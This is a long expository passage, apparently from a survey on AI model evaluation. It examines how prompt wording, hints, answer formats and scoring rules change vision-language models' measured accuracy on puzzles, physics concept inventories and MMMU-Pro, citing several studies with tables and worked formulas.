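The selection rule chooses the prompt whose lowest accuracy across the five models is highest. It chose a minimal framing with a JSON reply for four of the six tasks. The rule protects against a prompt that ruins one model's score, but it does not find any model's best score. None of the five models had more than four billion parameters, so the result doesn't show that this prompt also suited the much larger GPT 5.3 and Gemini models in the main experiments.

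### Rules, tips and worked examples for puzzles

Some tasks make no sense without added information. In the video game *The Witness*, the player draws a line through a grid from a start point to an exit, and symbols on the grid show conditions the line must meet, such as separating stones of different colours. A model can't infer these conditions from the picture, so the prompt has to state them.

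In *SPaRC*, Kaesberg, Wahle and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini 500 puzzles of this kind, written out as text. It solved 12.6% of them without a worked example and 15.8% with one. A second example did not raise accuracy further. When they rewrote the prompt to stress the rules for a valid path, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 21.0%, or 26 more puzzles, and the share of paths that ran through forbidden cells fell from 51.2% to 29.0%.

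The new prompt contained no information about specific puzzles. It reduced careless rule violations but did not help with planning, since o4-mini still solved only one of the 89 hardest puzzles. Kaesberg and colleagues chose what to stress after seeing which rules the model broke, so the gain might be smaller on puzzles where the model typically makes other mistakes.

*Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that uses pictures of the puzzles, prints two prompts. Besides telling the model to "solve the puzzle in the image", the default prompt already assigns an expert role, lists the rules, explains the coordinates and asks for step-by-step reasoning. The improved prompt adds definitions of terms such as "region", worked examples of regions, and a warning about the most common mistake. The paper doesn't report separate accuracies for the two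 prompts, so the closest evidence for the value of such clarifications is the gain of 5.2 points on text puzzles.

What the paper does measure is the effect of hints drawn into the picture:

| Picture (puzzles solved, %) | Qwen 3.5 397B | Qwen 3.5 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| Start and exit marked "S" and "E" | 32.6 | 23.0 | 9.2 |
| Row and column numbers | 16.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 |
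| Both | 45.8 | 35.0 | 22.4 |
| Coordinates printed in the cells | 47.8 | 40.0 | 25.0 |
| Coordinates, with symbols replaced by words | 48.4 | 37.6 | 26.2 |

Adding two letters to the pictures more than doubled the accuracy of all three models. The largest model had recognised the exit in only 48% of the original pictures, and a path to the wrong exit fails even if it is well planned. The paper describes these improvements as "partly by construction", because each hint supplies something that the task requires the model to find. Two weaker models, Gemma 3 27B and Mistral Small 3.2, stayed below 1% accuracy with every version of the picture.

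Rebus puzzles show much smaller effects. A rebus represents a phrase through the arrangement of words and images, such as the word "WATER" curving downwards for "waterfall". Lee, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Puzzled by Puzzles*, tested GPT-4o on 432 of them with three prompts:

| Prompt | Accuracy (%) | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request to solve the rebus | 18.75 | 81 |
| Explanation that the puzzle is a play on words, with encouragement to take time | 19.21 | 83 |
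| The same explanation with tips on position, size, direction and style | 19.68 | 85 |

One tip was that a word written backwards often means the answer contains "back". Even so, the best prompt led to only four more solved puzzles than the plain one. The 95% confidence interval for the plain prompt's accuracy is 15.3% to 22.5%, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

More specific help also made little difference. Lee and colleagues labelled each puzzle with the skills it requires, such as noticing that something is missing. Adding these labels to the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 2.0 points and o4-mini's by 1.6, but lowered GPT-4o mini's by 0.4. A worked example lowered o4-mini's accuracy by 2.3 points. Lee and colleagues suggest that the models can tell what kind of trick a puzzle uses but can't carry out the reasoning. That would explain why hints helped so much more with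 the *Witness* pictures, where they supplied what the models had failed to see.

### Controls for the content of a hint

An increase in accuracy after adding a hint doesn't prove that the model used it. The extra text might change the length or style of the reply, for example. *Beyond Captioning* (2024) tests this with mathematics, geometry and counting questions. Gemini 1.5 Flash saw each question without its image and wrote a suggested approach, a plausible but misleading approach, and a random string. Four models then answered the questions with one of these additions or with none:

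| Model (accuracy, %) | No hint | Suggested approach | Misleading approach | Random text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 42.7 | 44.3 | 43.9 | 41.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 28.1 | 32.5 | 28.9 | 30.6 |
| LLaVA | 9.7 | 12.5 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| Florence-2 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 4.9 |

Averaged over the four models, the suggested approach raised accuracy by 2.3 points, while the misleading approach and the random text each lowered it slightly, so the content mattered on average. But for Gemini, the misleading approach produced most of the gain that the suggested approach did, and for Phi, random text produced more than half of the corresponding gain. Without these controls, a tester would have attributed the whole improvement to the content of the suggested approach.

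### One word in a physics question

Changing a single word in a prompt can affect accuracy more than adding a paragraph of tips. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on the Classical Relativity Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice physics test with 21 items about motion as seen by different observers. The test was not publicly available at the time, so the models are very unlikely to have memorised the answers.

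Each model received a screenshot of each item 30 times, for 1,890 replies in total. The prompt instructed the model to describe the image, then derive the answer step by step, then give a letter. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning off because OpenAI's interface lets users set the temperature only in that mode. The Gemini models ran with reasoning on, their default.

One item concerns a body's acceleration in a frame of reference fixed to the body itself. The Italian original uses the phrase "solidale al corpo", which the English version first translated as "comoving". After GPT-5.2 failed this item almost every time, Tufino and colleagues replaced the word with "attached":

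| Wording (correct replies, %) | GPT-5.2, reasoning off | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "comoving" | 3 | 100 | 100 |
| "attached" | 80 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.2 went from 1 correct reply in 30 to 24 in 30, far more than chance could explain. Its written reasoning suggests that the ambiguity of "comoving" was the reason. In a frame attached to an accelerating body, the body never moves, so its acceleration is zero. But some treatments of special relativity use "comoving" for a frame that matches the body's velocity only for an instant, when the body is at rest in that frame but still accelerating. GPT-5.2 often used this second meaning, so its answer was wrong for the Italian question but defensible for the English one.

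The Gemini models may appear less sensitive to wording because of their reasoning mode, since the paper compares the two words on GPT-5.2 only with reasoning off. The result also comes from one item, chosen because a model had failed it, so it shows that one word can change a model's answer but not how often this happens.

### Errors that more reasoning did not repair

Tufino and colleagues then repeated the whole test on GPT-5.2 with reasoning set to medium and high. Mean accuracy rose from 73.3% to 84.9% and 85.9%, so nearly all of the gain came from the first step. These averages use the "attached" wording. The item-by-item results in the preprint by Tufino and colleagues show where the gain came from:

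| Item (correct replies, %) | Main error with reasoning off | Off | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum in free fall | physics | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Orbital motion | physics | 43 | 97 | 93 |
| Water in a container on a frictionless slope | reading the image | 7 | 60 | 90 |
| Item 20 | reading the image | 10 | 63 | 50 |
| Water in a container on a rough slope | reading the image | 3 | 23 | 13 |
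| Drone crossing a river | reading the image | 0 | 7 | 13 |

In the drone item, Alice passes under a bridge on a boat while a drone flies straight across the river. The question is how the drone's speed relative to Alice compares with its speed relative to a man on the bridge. If v_D is the drone's speed, v_B the boat's speed and θ the angle between their directions, the speed relative to Alice is v′, where:

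v′² = v_D² + v_B² − 2 × v_D × v_B × cos θ

The drone flies at right angles to the boat, so cos θ is zero and v′ must be greater than v_D. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 misread the drone's path as slanted along the boat's direction. The last term then depends on the two speeds, and the model chose "impossible to determine" in all 30 runs. That answer is correct for the drawing as the model read it, so more careful physics would not have changed it. Gemini 3 Flash answered the item correctly in 93% of runs, so at least one current model can usually read the drawing.

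Tufino and colleagues conclude that reasoning corrects errors in physics but not errors in reading images. Their results only partly support this, because accuracy on the frictionless slope problem rose from 7% to 90% even though the original errors were mainly visual. Perhaps longer reasoning sometimes leads a model to revise its reading of the image.

They also suggest that too much reasoning can hurt, because two items did worse at high reasoning effort than at medium. These drops were three and four replies out of 30, which could easily be chance. The runs with reasoning also used the provider's default sampling, so reasoning effort may not have been the only thing that changed.

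### When a hint is fair

Replacing "comoving" with "attached" was fair because the translation had introduced a second reading with a different answer, and the new word restored the question the test's designers had asked. Telling GPT-5.2 that the drone flies at right angles to the boat would probably have raised its score too, but the model is supposed to get that fact from the drawing. The drone item had only one correct answer without the hint, and 84% of the students who took the test found it.

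For the block on a slope, adding "The slope is at 30° to the horizontal" would be an unfair hint if the drawing clearly shows that angle, since reading the drawing is part of the problem. The same sentence would repair a faulty item if the drawing gives only the number 30° and doesn't show whether it is measured from the horizontal or the vertical. The tension would then be 9.8 N or 17 N depending on which is meant, and both are among the options.

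Whether a hint is appropriate often depends on what the test is for. Marking the start and exit of a *Witness* puzzle is reasonable in a test of planning, but it removes part of a test of reading pictures. A tester interested in both can report accuracy with and without the marks. Qwen 3.5 397B scored 14.4% without them and 32.6% with them, and the difference is a useful estimate of how much accuracy the model loses by failing to find the endpoints.

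In comparisons, everyone should also get the same help. One of the vocabulary hints in LEVANTE-bench tells the model that some options are misleading, which gives it an advantage over children who don't get the hint, even if the hint reveals nothing about any single word. Roles can also help one model and harm another, as the expert role did with InternVL, so identical wording doesn't guarantee equal help.

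A tester can check for an unfair hint by giving the model the question and the hint without the image. If accuracy is higher than with the question alone, the hint is probably supplying information that should have come from the image. This check can miss hints that help only when the model also has the image, such as advice on where to look.

Even fair corrections can bias a score if testers look for ambiguities only in the items that a model got wrong. Such corrections can hardly lower the score, while faulty items that the model happened to get right go uncorrected. It would be safer for reviewers who haven't seen the results to check every item. It also helps to report scores for both wordings, as Tufino and colleagues did for "comoving" and "attached". With the original word, GPT-5.2's average without reasoning would have been 69.7% instead of 73.3%.

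## When the answer format changes the score

A new prompt can raise measured accuracy either by helping the model or by making its replies easier to score. To tell these effects apart, a tester has to know how the scoring program finds the answer in each reply.

### From reply to mark

Programs score multiple-choice replies in four main ways. The strictest accepts only an option's letter. Another, pattern matching, searches a longer reply for the answer. For example, *Benchmarking and Mechanistic Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Cross-Depiction Assembly Instruction Alignment* (2026) looks for "Answer: X" and, if that fails, takes the first standalone letter from A to D.

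Likelihood scoring needs no written reply. A model gives every token in its vocabulary a score for coming next, and this method compares only the scores of the option letters:

ŷ = the letter c in {A, B, C, D} with the highest score z_c

*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026), a text-only study, uses this rule because it rules out invalid answers. In the fourth method, a second language model reads the reply. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read text inside images, instructs this second model to identify the chosen option without solving the question itself.

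Suppose a model gives this reply to the question about the block on a slope, where B is correct:

> A free-body diagram gives a tension of 2.0 × 9.8 × sin 30° = 9.8 N, so option B is correct.

| Scoring rule | Answer found | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Reply must be a single letter | none | wrong |
| First letter A–D that stands alone | A | wrong |
| Likelihood of the four letters | A | wrong |
| Second model as judge | B | right |

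The pattern matches the "A" in "A free-body diagram" as the option letter. Likelihood scoring can make the same mistake, because the word "A" and the option letter can be the same token. If the model always writes its most likely token, "A" must have had the highest score of the four letters.

Judges that follow different rules can also score the same reply differently. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, if a model mentions the right answer while reasoning but never commits to it, the judge records no answer. *TRAPSBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics questions about videos, has its judge extract a correct answer from the reasoning even if the model concludes that the question is unanswerable. A reply that works out the right answer and then calls the question unanswerable would fail under the first rule and could pass under the second.

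### Replies that the program can't read

Benchmarks differ in how they score unreadable replies. *JMed48k* (2026), a collection of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts them as wrong so that models can't gain accuracy by declining hard items. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026), an audit of released scoring code, found that MathVision also counts them as wrong, while MathVista has a language model try to extract an answer and, if that fails, assigns the reply to one of the options.

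*Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of facial emotion, excludes unreadable replies when calculating scores, so different models may be scored on different sets of images. Five of the models gave readable replies for all 2,500 images, but one did so for only 1,931 (77%).

The choice matters even when a model's ability is the same under both prompts. Suppose a model solves 60% of items under each of two prompts, but the program can't read 10% of the replies under one of them. If s is the share of items solved, f the share of unreadable replies and q the share of those replies that contain the right answer, then:

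Counted as wrong: A = s − f × q

Left out: A = (s − f × q) / (1 − f)

If parsing failures are independent of correctness, q equals s, and counting them as wrong gives 0.60 − 0.10 × 0.60 = 54%. The prompt appears to cost six points, although the model solved just as many items. The result changes if the failures are not independent:

| Right answers among the unreadable replies | Counted as wrong | Left out |
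|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| 60% (independent) | 54.0% | 60.0% |
| 100% | 50.0% | 55.6% |

It is often unsafe to assume that parsing failures are unrelated to wrong answers. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), a text-only study, reports a manual check of 500 replies in which the parser had failed on 1.3%. Nearly half of the replies that failed contained contradictory answers, and others were extremely long or repeated characters endlessly. Such replies are probably wrong more often than average, so leaving them out would raise accuracy slightly.

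Scoring scripts can also mark correct answers wrong. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a scoring script for multilingual maths problems that assumes English decimal points and can misread French and German numbers. This makes models look worse at maths in those languages than they are.

Averages can hide a formatting problem in one model. *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, reports that its program extracted an answer from 99.33% of proprietary models' replies and 95.07% of open models' replies, and concludes that formatting is not a meaningful source of failures. But the rate for Llama-4-Maverick was only 77.14%. If extraction failed equally often on correct and incorrect answers, and each failure was scored as wrong, a true accuracy of 60% would be measured as 46%.

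A high extraction rate doesn't prove that the scoring is accurate, because a program can extract the wrong thing, like the "A" in the invented reply. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on 36 text-only models and 15 tasks in *BERT-as-a-Judge*. They asked the models for a last line beginning "Final answer:" and compared the scores from pattern matching with those from a large language model, whose marks agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time.

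Pattern matching lowered Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 23.8 points, which dropped it about 18 places in the ranking. Unreadable replies caused only 0.5 points of the loss. The other 23.3 came from answers that the program extracted but failed to match correctly, which can happen when a model adds the option's text to its letter. On open-ended maths, by contrast, unreadable replies caused 29.0 of the 30.4 points that Llama-3 70B lost.

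Asking for more fields creates more chances for such errors. In *Seeing and Solving Are Not Enough for Vision-Language Models*, the standard scoring of questions about charts requires two correctly formatted fields, so a mistake in the second can invalidate a correct answer in the first. The effect can be small, though. Accepting replies with repeated fields raised the score of one version of Molmo by 0.3 points.

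### Changes in the model's behaviour

The audit of scoring code compares each mark with a human label and distinguishes two kinds of error. Over-credit is the share of items that the program marks right although the model did not choose the correct option. Under-credit is the share that it marks wrong although the model did. So:

Measured accuracy = share answered correctly + over-credit − under-credit

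A format instruction can change only the two scoring errors, but it can also change how the model works and therefore the share of questions it answers correctly. On the slope question, a letter-only instruction stops a model without a reasoning mode from writing out the calculation. If the model then wrongly picks C, the score falls even though the program reads the letter correctly.

Five of the prompts that Ismithdeen and colleagues tested differ mainly in how they ask for the letter:

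| Requested answer (accuracy on 4-option MMMU-Pro, %) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | InternVL2.5-38B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the letter of the best choice | 52.7 | 55.7 | 59.5 |
| Only the correct option, as a letter | 53.2 | 55.4 | 59.4 |
| "Best Choice:" and a letter | 59.0 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| "Answer:" and a letter | 61.3 | 57.9 | 58.6 |
| "Answer:" and a letter, on the last line | 66.2 | 65.8 | 57.7 |

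Parsing errors are unlikely to explain the score differences for GPT-4o and Gemini. These models scored lowest with the letter-only prompts, even though one-letter replies are the easiest to parse. They scored highest with the last-line prompt, which leaves room for reasoning. That room did not improve InternVL2.5-38B's score.

Sometimes a format instruction leads a model to reply without choosing an option. When a prompt ended with "(A/A/A/A)", Molmo-7B copied the string and lost 20.5 points on MMStar. InternVL2.5-1B replied "Incorrect" to a prompt that warned against incorrect answers, and lost 19.6 points on MVBench. A better parser would not help, because these replies contain no answer. The losses reflect real changes in behaviour, but they are weak evidence of how well the models understand images.

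### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

If the scoring program reads some answer formats more reliably than others, a model that answers consistently can look sensitive to its prompt. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that this explains much of the prompt sensitivity reported for language models. They tested four open and three proprietary models on six text-only benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The multiple-choice templates varied the instruction, the option labels and the answer format.

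Hua and colleagues compared conventional scoring with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method was likelihood scoring, which they applied only to the open models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation. A range of 1.7 points would fit.)

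They also measured whether the models kept the same order from one template to another, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ dₖ² / (K × (K² − 1))

K is the number of models and dₖ is the difference between model k's ranks under two templates. An unchanged order gives 1. With four models, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8. Averaged over all pairs of templates, the results for the four open models were:

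| Benchmark | Likelihood scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On the maths benchmark MATH, the average was 0.96 with either method, because its conventional program recognises equivalent expressions. Carefully written rules can therefore be as stable as a judge.

This is strong evidence that likelihood scoring can exaggerate prompt sensitivity. It is weaker evidence that programs misread correct replies, because on multiple-choice questions likelihood scoring compares probabilities before the model writes anything, while the other method reads what the model wrote. Gemma's lowest accuracy, 25%, is what random guessing among four options would give, so likelihood scoring probably failed completely with some templates.

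Nor did the judge remove all the instability. On GPQA Diamond, a correlation of 0.50 among four models still means that their order often changed. Human annotators also checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Its answers were either all right or all wrong on 73% of the questions overall, and on only 52% for GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but it means that more than a quarter of the questions changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, under at least one template. (On MATH, the solved examples changed along with the template, so wording was not the only cause.)

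None of the multiple-choice templates told the models to reason step by step or to reply with only a letter, so the study can't show that scoring explains the effects of those instructions. *Promptception* suggests that it doesn't. On MMStar, GPT-4o scored 51.0% when told to give only the letter and 62.3% when told to put the answer on the last line. A hand check of the paper's answer extraction on that benchmark found 99.3% agreement for GPT-4o and 99.7% for InternVL2.5-38B. Misreading 0.7% of replies could not produce a gap of 11 points. However, the check covered only those two models, and the paper doesn't state how the checked replies were spread across prompts.

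The two studies are fairly consistent, since rewording alone changed GPT-4o's accuracy on MMStar by less than three points. Rewording can still have a real effect on single items, such as the one in which Tufino and colleagues replaced "comoving" with "attached".

A judge model can also score answers inaccurately. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used the small model Qwen-3 0.6B as a judge on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, its marks were right only 50.2% of the time. Pattern matching was right 88.1% of the time, and the larger Qwen-3 14B was right 98.6% of the time.

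Likelihood scoring can work well. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, scoring by the probability of "yes" gave better results than parsing written replies. The paper pairs this method with a check on how much of the first-token probability falls on "yes" and "no" together. If a model puts almost all of its probability on other words, comparing those two is not very informative.

### A chat template

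Instruction-tuned models learn from conversations formatted with a chat template, an arrangement of special markers that shows where each message begins and ends. A program that runs an open model can include or omit this template without changing the wording of the question.

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, tested language models on patterns such as AAABAAA, which continues with B. The prompts contained three solved examples, and the patterns consisted of words or symbols. Adding the chat template raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 33.5% to 80.5% with symbols and from 84.5% to 91.0% with English words. The questions contained no images, so these figures can't be used to predict the effect on a vision-language model.

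An item counted as right only if the correct answer was the most likely next token in the model's entire vocabulary, so a model that recognised the pattern but would have started its reply with "The" got no credit. The template may therefore have helped the model recognise patterns, or only helped it start its reply with the answer. Comparing only the model's scores for the four options would help separate these explanations. Pinier and colleagues warn that low accuracy without the template does not show a lack of ability.

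### Answer options created by the prompt

A prompt can also change the score by adding answer options that the benchmark doesn't contain. One *Promptception* prompt adds "Not sure", "Evidence not sufficient to answer" and "I'll answer later" as options E, F and G. Every question already has a correct option, so choosing an added one is always scored as wrong.

The main effect is on guessing. If a model knows the answers to a share s of the items and guesses the rest among k options, its expected accuracy is:

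A = s + (1 − s) / k

A model that can answer 40% of the questions without guessing scores 55% with four options if it guesses at random on the rest. If it selects "Not sure" instead of guessing, it scores 40%, a loss of 15 points with no change in what it can answer. With ten options the loss is only six points, because a random guess is right one time in ten rather than one in four.

Molmo-7B's accuracy on MMStar fell from 55.9% to 34.1% with the added options, and Ismithdeen and colleagues found that it often chose E or F. By the formula, a score of 55.9% with four options per question corresponds to answering about 41% of the questions without guessing. If the model had chosen a new option every time it would otherwise have guessed, its accuracy would have fallen only to about 41%, so it probably also chose the new options on questions it could answer. Qwen2-VL-7B lost 10.4 points on MMMU-Pro,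 while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro moved by less than half a point on MMStar. The prompt also differed from the baseline in other ways.

"None of these" differs from "Not sure" because it means that all the listed options are wrong. On a sound four-option item, it adds a fifth, incorrect choice, which lowers the chance of a correct blind guess from one in four to one in five. It is useful when an item is faulty. Suppose a misprint turns option B of the slope question into "8.9 N". A model that calculates 9.8 N could then reject all four options if the prompt permits it, as the prompt in one study of physics tests did. Otherwise, it might pick B as the closest value and be marked correct.

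A model may not reject all the options even when the prompt allows it to. Farajidizaji and Raina cite work by Góral and colleagues (2025) in which models still picked one of the listed options when none was valid. The scoring also has to allow for rejections. Likelihood scoring over A to D can't record them, and a benchmark whose answer key still lists B for the misprinted question would mark a correct rejection wrong.

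## One model, the same physics tests, different prompts

Two papers from 2025 report GPT-4o's accuracy on the same four physics tests. One used a prompt that was little more than "Answer the question in the image", while the other required the model to describe each problem and explain its reasoning before answering. The differences between their scores can't be attributed to the prompt alone, because the papers also differ in model version, number of runs, images and scoring, and several of these could move a score by a few points.

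Like the relativity test that Tufino and colleagues used, the four tests are concept inventories, which are multiple-choice tests of whether students understand physics concepts. Of their 102 items, 100 require reading a diagram or graph.

### The scores in the two papers

Polverini and Gregorcic (2025), in *Multimodal large language models and physics visual tasks*, compared 15 models from three companies. They sent each item as a screenshot with a short prompt. They instructed the model to answer the question in the image, reply N if no option was correct, and repeat its answer on the last line as "Answer:" followed by a letter. They deliberately left out solved examples and any request to reason step by step.

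Kortemeyer, Babayeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System*, tested GPT-4o on 54 inventories, many of them in several languages. Their system message gives the model the role of an expert in physics and mathematics, and tells it to calculate step by step and to look at graphics more than once if necessary. The prompt then asks it to document its reasoning before choosing an answer. A JSON schema requires separate fields for a description of the problem, an explanation and the answer, in that order. Kortemeyer and colleagues added the first two fields to make the model reason in writing, so this is a structured prompt whose stages come partly from the output format.

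| Test (GPT-4o accuracy, %) | Items | Short prompt | Long prompt | Gap (points) | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEMA (electricity and magnetism) | 31 | 57.1 | 66 | +8.9 | 3.3 |
| TUG-K (graphs of motion) | 26 | 50.4 | 55 | +4.6 | 3.7 |
| QMVI (quantum mechanics in pictures) | 25 | 22.4 | 32 | +9.6 | 4.2 |
| FTGOT (mirrors and lenses) | 20 | 36.5 | 27 | −9.5 | 4.9 |

(One passage in the paper by Kortemeyer and colleagues gives the FTGOT score as 26%.)

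The last column estimates how much the gap could vary by chance from one set of runs to another. Polverini and Gregorcic submitted each item ten times and Kortemeyer and colleagues three times. If SD is the standard deviation of the score on a single pass through a test, then:

SE = SD × √(1/10 + 1/3) ≈ 0.66 × SD

Polverini and Gregorcic report standard deviations for GPT-4o of 5.0 to 7.5 points, depending on the test. The table is based on the assumption that the model varied as much in the other paper. If so, the TUG-K gap is 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. The gaps on BEMA and QMVI are 2.7 and 2.3 standard errors, so something other than chance probably contributed to them.

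### Which way each difference pushes

Seven differences between the papers could have affected the long prompt's lead over the short one:

| Difference | Short prompt | Long prompt | Effect on the long prompt's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions about method | none | expert role, description, explanation | probably increases it |
| Version of GPT-4o | November 2024 | August 2024 | unknown; reduces it if the newer version is better |
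| Runs per item | 10 | 3 | either way |
| Option to reply N | yes | no | increases it |
| BEMA items that share a figure | separate screenshots | one combined screenshot | probably reduces it |
| FTGOT scoring | answer only | answer and reason | probably reduces it |
| Maximum length of reply | none stated | 1,000 tokens | reduces it, if it has any effect |

The instructions about method probably matter less than they seem to, because GPT-4o also wrote more than an answer letter under the short prompt, averaging about 153 tokens per item. The large gaps on MMMU-Pro came from comparing replies with and without written reasoning, and the two prompts here don't differ in that way. The long prompt adds a role, a description of the problem and perhaps a fuller explanation. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe the question first hardly changed its accuracy on MMMU-Pro.

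Polverini and Gregorcic offered the letter N to reduce lucky guesses, and they marked it as wrong. TUG-K has five options, so a blind guess is right one time in five. To lose 4.6 points by replying N instead of guessing blindly, GPT-4o would have had to do so on 23% of the items. That seems a lot, although the paper doesn't give the number of N replies. However, N can replace an answer that has a better chance of being right than a blind guess, because a model that slightly misreads a graph might otherwise pick the nearest option, which could well be correct.

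Neither paper compares the two versions of GPT-4o. A newer version is usually better, which would have favoured the short prompt, but this does not reliably predict the result on any particular test. On the four inventories together, for example, GPT-4.1 mini scored 53.8% and the larger GPT-4.1 scored 52.5%.

The long prompt's 8.9-point advantage on BEMA is more surprising because the screenshots used with it should, if anything, have made the test harder. Sixteen of BEMA's 31 items share a figure with another item. Polverini and Gregorcic copied the figure so that each item could stand alone, while Kortemeyer and colleagues kept linked items in one image. Their model therefore had to keep several questions and lists of options apart in a single reply. In some inventories it confused problem numbers with the numbers of the scenarios in a picture, and the researchers had to correct this by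 hand.

The two papers used different versions of FTGOT. On the original test, students give an answer, their confidence in it, a reason for it, and their confidence in that reason. Polverini and Gregorcic kept only the answer, while Kortemeyer and colleagues kept the answer and the reason. If Kortemeyer and colleagues counted an item as correct only when both were right, a model of equal ability would score lower on their version. For example, a model that got 36.5% of the answers right would score 27% if it also chose the right reason in 74% of those cases. Their paper doesn't specify how they combined the answer and reason, and if each counted separately, the score could be higher or lower.

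Both papers used a temperature of 0.7 and ignored BEMA's special rules for linked answers, so neither choice can explain the gaps. Polverini and Gregorcic co-wrote both papers, which shows that even researchers who know each other's methods can produce scores that aren't comparable because their studies had different purposes.

The results on BEMA and QMVI could reflect a benefit from the long prompt, but they fit equally well with the August version being better at those tests. To find out, a tester would have to run both prompts on one version with the same images and scoring. This would be cheap, since ten passes through all 102 items with the short prompt cost about $4 at the prices Polverini and Gregorcic report.

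### Earlier ChatGPT scores

Earlier results for the same tests make a simple prompt effect less likely. In *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations*, Polverini, Melin and colleagues (2024) uploaded BEMA screenshots to the ChatGPT website without adding any text. ChatGPT-4o scored 59.8% over 30 runs per item. They also cite earlier work in which ChatGPT-4o scored 58.6% on TUG-K.

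| GPT-4o (accuracy, %) | BEMA | TUG-K |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT website, 2024 | 59.8 | 58.6 |
| August 2024 version, long prompt | 66 | 55 |
| November 2024 version, short prompt | 57.1 | 50.4 |

The long prompt has the highest score on BEMA but not on TUG-K. Its TUG-K score comes from only three runs and could easily be three or four points too low, so the order of the top two is uncertain. The short prompt has the lowest score on both tests. If the TUG-K result for ChatGPT also came from images alone, as the BEMA result did, adding "Answer the question in the image" would appear to have lowered accuracy by eight points. Such a harmless sentence is unlikely to have caused that drop, and the N option, the later model version and the difference between a website and a programming interface are all more plausible causes.

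A model may have instructions even when an upload includes no text, because a chat product can have its own system message, which users don't see. Polverini and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had built step-by-step reasoning into ChatGPT's hidden instructions, because the replies nearly always contained it.

Their paper also shows how much depends on the scoring. ChatGPT often described the right answer and then gave the wrong letter, especially when the options were arrows or graphs scattered around a figure. Polverini and colleagues therefore scored every reply twice, by the letter it stated and by the meaning of what it said:

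| BEMA accuracy (%) | By letter | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | 50.2 | 60.7 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 59.8 | 67.0 |

One item accounted for 3.1 of ChatGPT-4o's 7.2 extra points. The model described the correct voltage graph every time but failed to pick it out from six options. Scoring by meaning could also lower accuracy. ChatGPT-4 lost 40 points on one item because it had mostly chosen the correct letter by mistake.

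The choice of scoring could change the conclusion about the prompt. Kortemeyer and colleagues measured 66% on BEMA with their long prompt. The prompt appears to have had no effect if that result is compared with the 67.0%, but to have raised accuracy by about six points if it is compared with the 59.8%. The score by letter is the better match because their JSON reply also had to contain a letter, but a reader who saw only "ChatGPT-4o, BEMA, 67%" could not know this.

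Polverini and Gregorcic (2024), in *Performance of freely available vision-capable chatbots on the test of understanding graphs*, gave four chatbots each TUG-K item 30 times. Two of the chatbots received only a screenshot of the item. Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini did not accept an image without text, so they also received the prompt "Answer the question in the image."

| Chatbot | Text with the image | TUG-K accuracy (%) |
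|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4 | none | 41.9 |
| Copilot | one sentence | 25.8 |
| Gemini | one sentence | 18.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | none | 17.9 |

Copilot and ChatGPT-4 both ran on GPT-4, but Copilot scored 16 points lower. Polverini and Gregorcic think the likely cause is how each company adapted the model, including its fine-tuning and hidden instructions. They also noticed that ChatGPT-4 reasoned step by step more often than the other three. The gap should not be attributed to the added sentence. Gemini and Claude scored about the same with and without the sentence, at roughly the level of guessing, so their scores can't be used to measure its effect either.

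In one comparison in their 2025 paper, Polverini and Gregorcic changed only the reasoning mode. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with it on and off, using the same prompt, images, scoring and number of runs. Accuracy over the four tests was 66.8% with reasoning and 62.5% without, each with a standard error of about one point. The gain was 8.4 points on QMVI and only one point on FTGOT. Because nothing else changed, it is reasonable to credit these gains to the reasoning mode.

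### Templates for MMMU-Pro

Published benchmark scores have the same problem on a larger scale. MMMU-Pro is a good example because several harnesses and developers have made public their templates, the fixed text into which a harness inserts each question.

| Template | Items | Place of the instruction | Written reasoning | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro, step by step | question as text | after the question | requested | "Answer:" and a letter on the last line |
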